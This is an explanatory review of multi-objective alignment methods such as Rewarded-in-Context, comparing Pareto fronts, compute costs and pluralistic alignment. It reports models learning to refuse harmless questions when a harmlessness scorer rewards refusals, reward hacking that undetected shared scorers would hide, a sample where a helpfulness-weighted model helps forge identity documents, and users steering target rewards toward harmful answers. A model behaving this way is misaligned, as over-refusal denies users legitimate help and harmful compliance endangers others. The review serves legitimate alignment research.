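With two objectives, both targets are at their maximum when the weights are equal, so raising one weight further only lowers the other objective's target. The favoured objective's score then rises only if the model has learned that a lower score on one objective allows a higher score on the other. Plotting each score against its target as well as its weight would be useful, as would repeating the test with p = 2, where the favoured objective's target keeps rising with its weight.

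### Whether the answers are actually better

Most of these scores come from the same reward models that labelled RiC's training data, so they cannot reveal reward hacking. An evaluator can detect it with a held-out reward model, which is not used in training or labelling. Lee and colleagues rescored each method's existing answers for harmlessness and helpfulness with held-out models. MAESTRO still had the outermost front. RiC's front fell well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning, on both HH-RLHF and BeaverTails.

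Lee and colleagues explain that RiC learns to reproduce the values of particular scorers, which makes it especially dependent on them. This is plausible but incomplete, because the other methods also train against those scorers. It may also matter that RiC has no drift penalty and that it requests extreme scores, where a scorer's quirks may have more effect. On BeaverTails, RiC already had the lowest hypervolume for this pair among the five methods in the results table before the scorers changed, so some of the gap there predates the change.

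In the HH-RLHF test, the harmlessness scorer used in training gives high scores to refusals even when the question is harmless, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The held-out scorer penalises those refusals. Every method learned to refuse too much when harmlessness had a high weight, which made every front worse. Lee and colleagues therefore treat BeaverTails, where refusing is usually correct, as the cleaner test, but RiC's front collapsed there too.

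Yang and colleagues' published sample answers show a related problem. In one conversation, a user wants help getting a bank job under a fake identity. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists the documents to forge. With equal weights, it gives ordinary advice on applying for a job. With all the weight on harmlessness, it asks what a fake identity is, without refusing or explaining what is wrong with the request. It also responds as if it didn't understand in the other examples, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such answers are not necessarily helpful. *ParetoHqD* (2025), which presents another rival method, describes RiC's answers as increasingly repetitive and confused as the weight on harmlessness grows.

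Some independent evidence is more favourable. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B with several methods and had DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model with no part in the training, grade the answers at equal weights. Averaged over helpfulness and harmlessness, RiC scored 6.49, Rewarded Soups 6.18 and their own method 7.49. But one setting is weak evidence about the whole front, and this test leaves out the harmless extreme, where RiC's sample answers were worst.

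Yang et al. report no human ratings. He et al. also relied on reward models, and they concede that human evaluation would be stronger evidence. Human evaluation should cover the extreme settings and include many harmless questions, because a model that refuses everything can score very well on harmful ones.

### What the control costs

The RiC paper claims that RiC needs about 10% of the GPU hours of MORLHF. In the original experiment on harmlessness and helpfulness, RiC with two online rounds took 153.2 GPU hours, Rewarded Soups took 622.7 for its two runs, and MORLHF took 1,477.1 for five. The 10% figure compares RiC with all five MORLHF runs. A single MORLHF run averaged about 295 hours, and RiC took roughly half that.

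Lee and colleagues measured how long each method took on BeaverTails with faster GPUs. RiC took 20.1 hours and Rewarded Soups took 18.5. Eleven MORLHF runs took 101.9 hours, or about 9.3 hours each, so RiC now took longer than two MORLHF runs. The table shows RiC's time as a percentage of the time each alternative took. The entries for eleven runs in the original and five in the retest are extrapolated from the time per run.

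| RiC's cost as a share of | Original, HH-RLHF | Retest, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| One MORLHF run | 52% | 217% |
| Rewarded Soups (two runs) | 25% | 109% |
| Five MORLHF runs | 10% | 43% |
| Eleven MORLHF runs | 5% | 20% |

The size of the dataset could account for most of the difference between the columns. A MORLHF run goes through the prompts once, so the time it takes grows with the number of prompts, and HH-RLHF has more than five times as many training prompts as BeaverTails. RiC takes roughly the same time on both, because its published settings fix the number of training steps and the number of answers generated per online round. If a MORLHF run in the retest had covered 160,000 prompts instead of 30,000, it would have taken about 49 hours. RiC's 20.1 hours would then have been 41% of the time for one MORLHF run, not far from the original 52%.

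Developers can therefore expect RiC to save the most compute with many preference vectors and a large dataset. For a smaller dataset, they could shorten the training. One pass through BeaverTails would take 3,750 offline steps instead of 20,000, though the effect on the Pareto front is unknown. Skipping the online rounds in the original experiment would have cut RiC's compute to less than 4% of what five MORLHF runs used.

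Avoiding reinforcement learning does not guarantee lower GPU time. MAESTRO, which uses PPO, took 8.95 GPU hours on BeaverTails, less than half of RiC's total.

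## Choosing between RiC, multi-objective RLHF and pluralistic alignment

MORLHF, Rewarded Soups and RiC are not the only ways to give users a choice of trade-offs. Two others, MODPO and multi-objective decoding, rest on a formula for the ideal outcome of RLHF. For a single reward r, the model that maximises the RLHF objective is

π*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The ideal model keeps the SFT model's range of answers but shifts probability towards those with high rewards.

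### Training on comparisons and mixing predictions

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this formula to avoid reinforcement learning. Solving it for the reward gives β log(π*/π_SFT) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the loss for training a reward model, where the extra term cancels because both answers have the same prompt:

L = −log σ( β log( π(y₊ | x) / π_SFT(y₊ | x) ) − β log( π(y₋ | x) / π_SFT(y₋ | x) ) )

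Minimising this loss trains the language model directly on human comparisons.

MODPO adds further objectives. Suppose people have compared answers for helpfulness, and a reward model r₂ scores harmlessness. With weights w₁ and w₂, the formula makes w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ equal to β log(π/π_SFT) plus a term for the prompt. Solving for r₁ and putting the result into the loss gives

L = −log σ( [ β Δlog(π/π_SFT) − w₂ Δr₂ ] / w₁ )

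where Δ means the value for the preferred answer minus the value for the rejected one. If the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one, Δr₂ is negative. The loss is then lower from the start, and training raises that answer's probability less. Because the weights are part of the loss, each preference vector still needs its own model.

Multi-objective decoding trains one model per objective, as Rewarded Soups does, but mixes the models' predictions instead of their parameters. For each possible next token, it raises each model's probability to the power of that objective's weight, multiplies the results and rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose the helpful model gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, while the harmless model gives them 20% and 80%. With equal weights, the products are √(0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.42 and √(0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.28, so the mixture gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%. If both models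 share a starting point and a value of β, mixing the probabilities of whole answers this way gives exactly the ideal model for the weighted reward, and mixing token by token approximates it.

The drawback is that every model has to run for every token at inference, as *Which Preferences to Train On?* points out. Rewarded Soups runs only one model, but *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) argues that averaging parameters again for each query takes a lot of computation when users choose different weights.

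### Putting the weights in the prompt

Gupta and colleagues' own method, MO-ODPO, trains one model that takes a vector of preference weights in its prompt. Each training step draws random weights, adds them to a prompt and samples two answers from the model. Reward models score both answers, and a DPO step trains the model to prefer the one with the higher weighted sum. Which answer that is can depend on the weights. Suppose one answer scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, and the other scores 0.5 and 0.7. With 70% of the weight on helpfulness, the first wins by 0.62 to 0.56. With 70% on harmlessness, the second wins by 0.64 to 0.38.

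MOC, the method of He and colleagues, uses PPO on the weighted reward and adds a penalty when the mean squared error between the model's average scores and the preference vector exceeds a set threshold. At each update, MOC calculates a balance between the reward and the penalty that improves both where possible. Because the penalty compares scores directly with preference weights, its effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

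MAESTRO also uses PPO on the weighted reward, but it changes which preference vectors it trains on. It draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over weights that sum to one, and repeatedly shifts that distribution towards the preferences on which the current model performs worst. To find these preferences, it ranks the answers in a batch on each objective and combines the ranks using the requested weights. A low score may mean that the model needs more training with those weights, or only that the objectives conflict strongly there, and MAESTRO does not distinguish between these cases.

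| Method | Models to train and store | Training | To serve a new preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | One per preference vector | PPO on the weighted reward | Train another model |
| MODPO | One per preference vector | DPO on human comparisons, adjusted by reward models | Train another model |
| Rewarded Soups | One per objective | PPO on each reward | Average the parameters again |
| Multi-objective decoding | One per objective | RLHF or DPO on each objective | Run all models for every token |
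| RiC | One | SFT on answers labelled with scores | Change the target rewards in the prompt |
| MO-ODPO | One | DPO on the model's own answers | Change the weights in the prompt |
| MOC | One | PPO on the weighted reward, with a penalty | Change the weights in the prompt |
| MAESTRO | One | PPO on the weighted reward, with shifting preferences | Change the weights in the prompt |

### Imitating scores or optimising them

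RiC and the last three methods look almost the same to a user, but they train the model differently. Suppose a model is asked for high scores on both objectives and writes a mediocre answer. RiC relabels the answer with its actual scores, so the model learns to write such answers when someone requests mediocre scores. The other three methods make the answer less probable for the weights the model was given.

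This is the basis of He and colleagues' main objection, that RiC "lacks an explicit policy improvement mechanism" and so has limited ability to push the Pareto front outwards. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that chooses what to write.) They make the same criticism of Rewarded Soups, although it trains each of its models with PPO, so they seem to object that no training step optimises the particular trade-off a user requests.

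RiC's online stage weakens the objection because it moves the training data towards the Pareto front, which improved the results in Yang and colleagues' tests. But this improvement is indirect. RiC's loss never favours a higher score over a lower one, so any gain depends on the model happening to write better answers.

Gupta and colleagues found signs of such a limit. They trained PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, on Reddit summaries with RiC and with MO-ODPO, and compared the fronts after one, two and three epochs (passes through the training data). RiC spread its outputs along a good front early but then stopped improving. MO-ODPO's outputs started with higher rewards but close together, and spread out with more training. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the nature of SFT may explain RiC's plateau. But the test varied the number of epochs, not the number of online rounds with fresh answers,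 so it doesn't show how much repeated rounds could improve RiC.

In principle, imitation has one advantage over maximising a weighted sum, which gives no reason to favour answer B (the outline with a warning) in the locked-door example. A RiC user could request B's scores, 6 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, if the interface exposed the target rewards and not just the preference vector.

RiC's mapping needs the minimum and maximum of every reward in advance, which adds little work because developers have to score the whole dataset anyway. MO-ODPO also needs reward bounds, to put the objectives on a common scale. MAESTRO does not need bounds, but its model trains on the raw weighted sum, so a reward with a wide range can have more influence than its weight alone would give it.

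The methods that train on weights are sensitive to which weights are used. With too many extreme preference vectors, Gupta and colleagues' model for helpfulness and harmlessness collapsed into two modes, one helpful and one harmless. On summaries, too many balanced vectors made all the outputs cluster around one point. Lee and colleagues found that, within one dataset, balanced vectors worked well for harmlessness against helpfulness but collapsed the front for humour against helpfulness, while extreme vectors restored it. A developer who uses a fixed distribution may therefore have to tune it for each pair of objectives. RiC avoids this choice but depends on which combinations of scores its data contains.

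### Three kinds of pluralism

With all these methods, developers choose the objectives in advance and one user's weights settle the trade-off. Research on pluralistic alignment addresses the broader question of how AI systems can serve people with different values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three kinds of pluralistic model in *Position*. The question of whether it is right to genetically engineer animals to grow organs for human patients can illustrate how they differ.

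An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable. Asked about transplanting animal organs into people, the model would present the case for saving patients alongside objections based on animal welfare, religion and the risk of disease. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor choice could create false balance.

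A model with steerable pluralism answers from a perspective that the user selects. It would oppose the practice if asked to reason as an animal-rights advocate, and would probably support it if asked to put patients first.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of that population approves of a practice, about 60% of the model's answers should express approval. This is useful for simulating surveys, but less useful for a person who wants advice, because they get one view at random.

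Sorensen and colleagues also describe three types of benchmark. A multi-objective benchmark reports a separate score for each objective, so every model that no other model dominates counts as a leader. A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can move between different trade-offs between objectives on request. A jury-pluralistic benchmark models the judgements of individual people and combines them by an explicit rule.

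RiC belongs with trade-off steering, which Sorensen and colleagues define by a demanding test. For any set of weights, the model's output for those weights must score at least as high under them as its output for any other weights. Suppose a request for 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness earns scores of 6 and 5, while a request for equal weights earns 6.5 and 5.5. Under the 70/30 weights, the first output scores 5.7 and the second scores 6.2, so the model fails the test.

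### What RiC leaves out

A RiC model trained for helpfulness and harmlessness could answer the question about animal organs more fully or more cautiously, but neither setting determines whether it argues from animal welfare, religious belief or the needs of patients. Developers could add a reward model for one of those values, but they would have to build it, relabel the data and train again. Some people also hold that certain values cannot be traded against each other at all, a view that Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge is incompatible with trade-off steering.

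A reward model can also hide disagreement among annotators. Suppose 60% of annotators judge answer A less harmful than answer B, and 40% judge the reverse. The loss for training the reward model is lowest when A scores log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than B. The gap would be the same if every annotator were slightly unsure and chose A 60% of the time. The scores therefore don't show whether annotators disagreed with each other or were each unsure, and a user who asks for more harmlessness gets the majority's view of what is harmless.

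RiC also has no rule for deciding between people. A preference vector can describe one user's priorities, but a school or a government has to serve many people with one policy. Jury-pluralistic benchmarks make that decision explicit with a welfare function. For n people who give an answer scores j₁ to j_n, one family of such functions is

W_α = ( (j₁^(1−α) + … + j_n^(1−α)) / n )^(1/(1−α))

The parameter α sets how much weight the formula gives to the people who are worst off. The formula is the ordinary average at α = 0 and the geometric mean at α = 1, and it approaches the lowest score as α goes to infinity. Suppose three people score one answer 9, 9 and 2, and another 6, 6 and 5. The first answer has the higher average, 6.7 against 5.7, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 5.6 against 5.5, and the higher minimum, 5 against 2. No setting of RiC's weights can express this choice,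 because the weights apply to objectives rather than people.

### Pluralism in recent experiments

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to give several perspectives in one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to list perspectives on a situation and then summarise them. The main reward was the share of reference perspectives that an answer covered, with smaller rewards for avoiding repetition and for correct formatting. Without the reward for avoiding repetition, the models raised coverage by writing longer and longer answers.

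On Fu and colleagues' test set, a trained Qwen3 8B scored 47.2 for coverage. The same model scored 27.3 when prompted to give several perspectives, and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with such a prompt. On a separate benchmark, GPT-5.4 led by 0.441 to 0.428, so part of the trained model's advantage probably came from learning the kind of perspective in its own dataset. A language model wrote those reference perspectives and people reviewed them, but Fu and colleagues warn that they may favour majority values.

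Prompting did better than Modular Pluralism in *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of health questions on which people's values differ. In Modular Pluralism, several models, each trained on text from a different community, comment on a question, and a main model combines their comments. On the Overton test, prompting covered more of the relevant values for all eight aligned models and for six of the eight unaligned ones. The best result came from prompting an aligned Gemma 7B, which covered 41% of the values, compared with 22% for the modular method on the same model.

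The modular method did relatively better in Fu and colleagues' test, where it and the prompted GPT-5.4 both scored 39.2. Its disadvantage on health questions may come from the communities its models represent. Shetty and colleagues found that these communities' comments left out many of the relevant values.

Like RiC, *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) steers with target scores, but it chooses between existing answers instead of writing new ones. Given five scored examples, a language model rates each candidate answer on attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, and the system picks the answer whose ratings are closest to the user's targets. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it picked the right one of two answers 68.4% of the time on HelpSteer2 data, compared with 57.2% when the prompt only described the targets and about 50% for random choice. The method needs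 no training for new attributes, but it takes longer to run and can only be as good as the candidates. It could complement RiC by picking the closest of several answers that a RiC model writes for the same targets.

### Who may set the weights

Giving users control also lets them ask for harmful answers. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could do this by putting harmful target rewards in the prompt, and they say all methods that train a model on such conditions have this problem. They recommend additional checks and filters but do not test any.

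RiC's mapping makes the problem worse. Zero weight on harmlessness means that MORLHF ignores harmlessness in training, whereas RiC sets the harmlessness target to the bottom of its range, which amounts to requesting a harmful answer. Less extreme settings carry some risk too. Gupta and colleagues asked several models how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller, with 80% weight on helpfulness and 20% on harmlessness. RiC suggested a new résumé with a fake name and address, but warned of trouble if caught. MO-ODPO advised against the plan and listed its risks. This is only one example, but it shows that blocking zero weights would not be enough.

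Sorensen and colleagues argue that users should be able to customise a model only within an acceptable range. One way to set such a range is to fix a minimum score for some objectives. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* does this with a method called MOPO, which maximises one main objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. With weights, a large enough gain in helpfulness can always make up for a loss in harmlessness, but a minimum rules out that exchange. In the locked-door example, the most helpful answer with a harmlessness score of at least 5 is B, which would not be chosen under any set of weights.

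An operator of a RiC model could imitate this by setting a minimum harmlessness target and removing any reward markers that users type. But the target doesn't guarantee the answer's actual score, which could still fall below the minimum. To enforce the minimum, the operator would have to score each answer with a reward model before sending it and reject those that fall short. RiC otherwise needs a reward model only during training.
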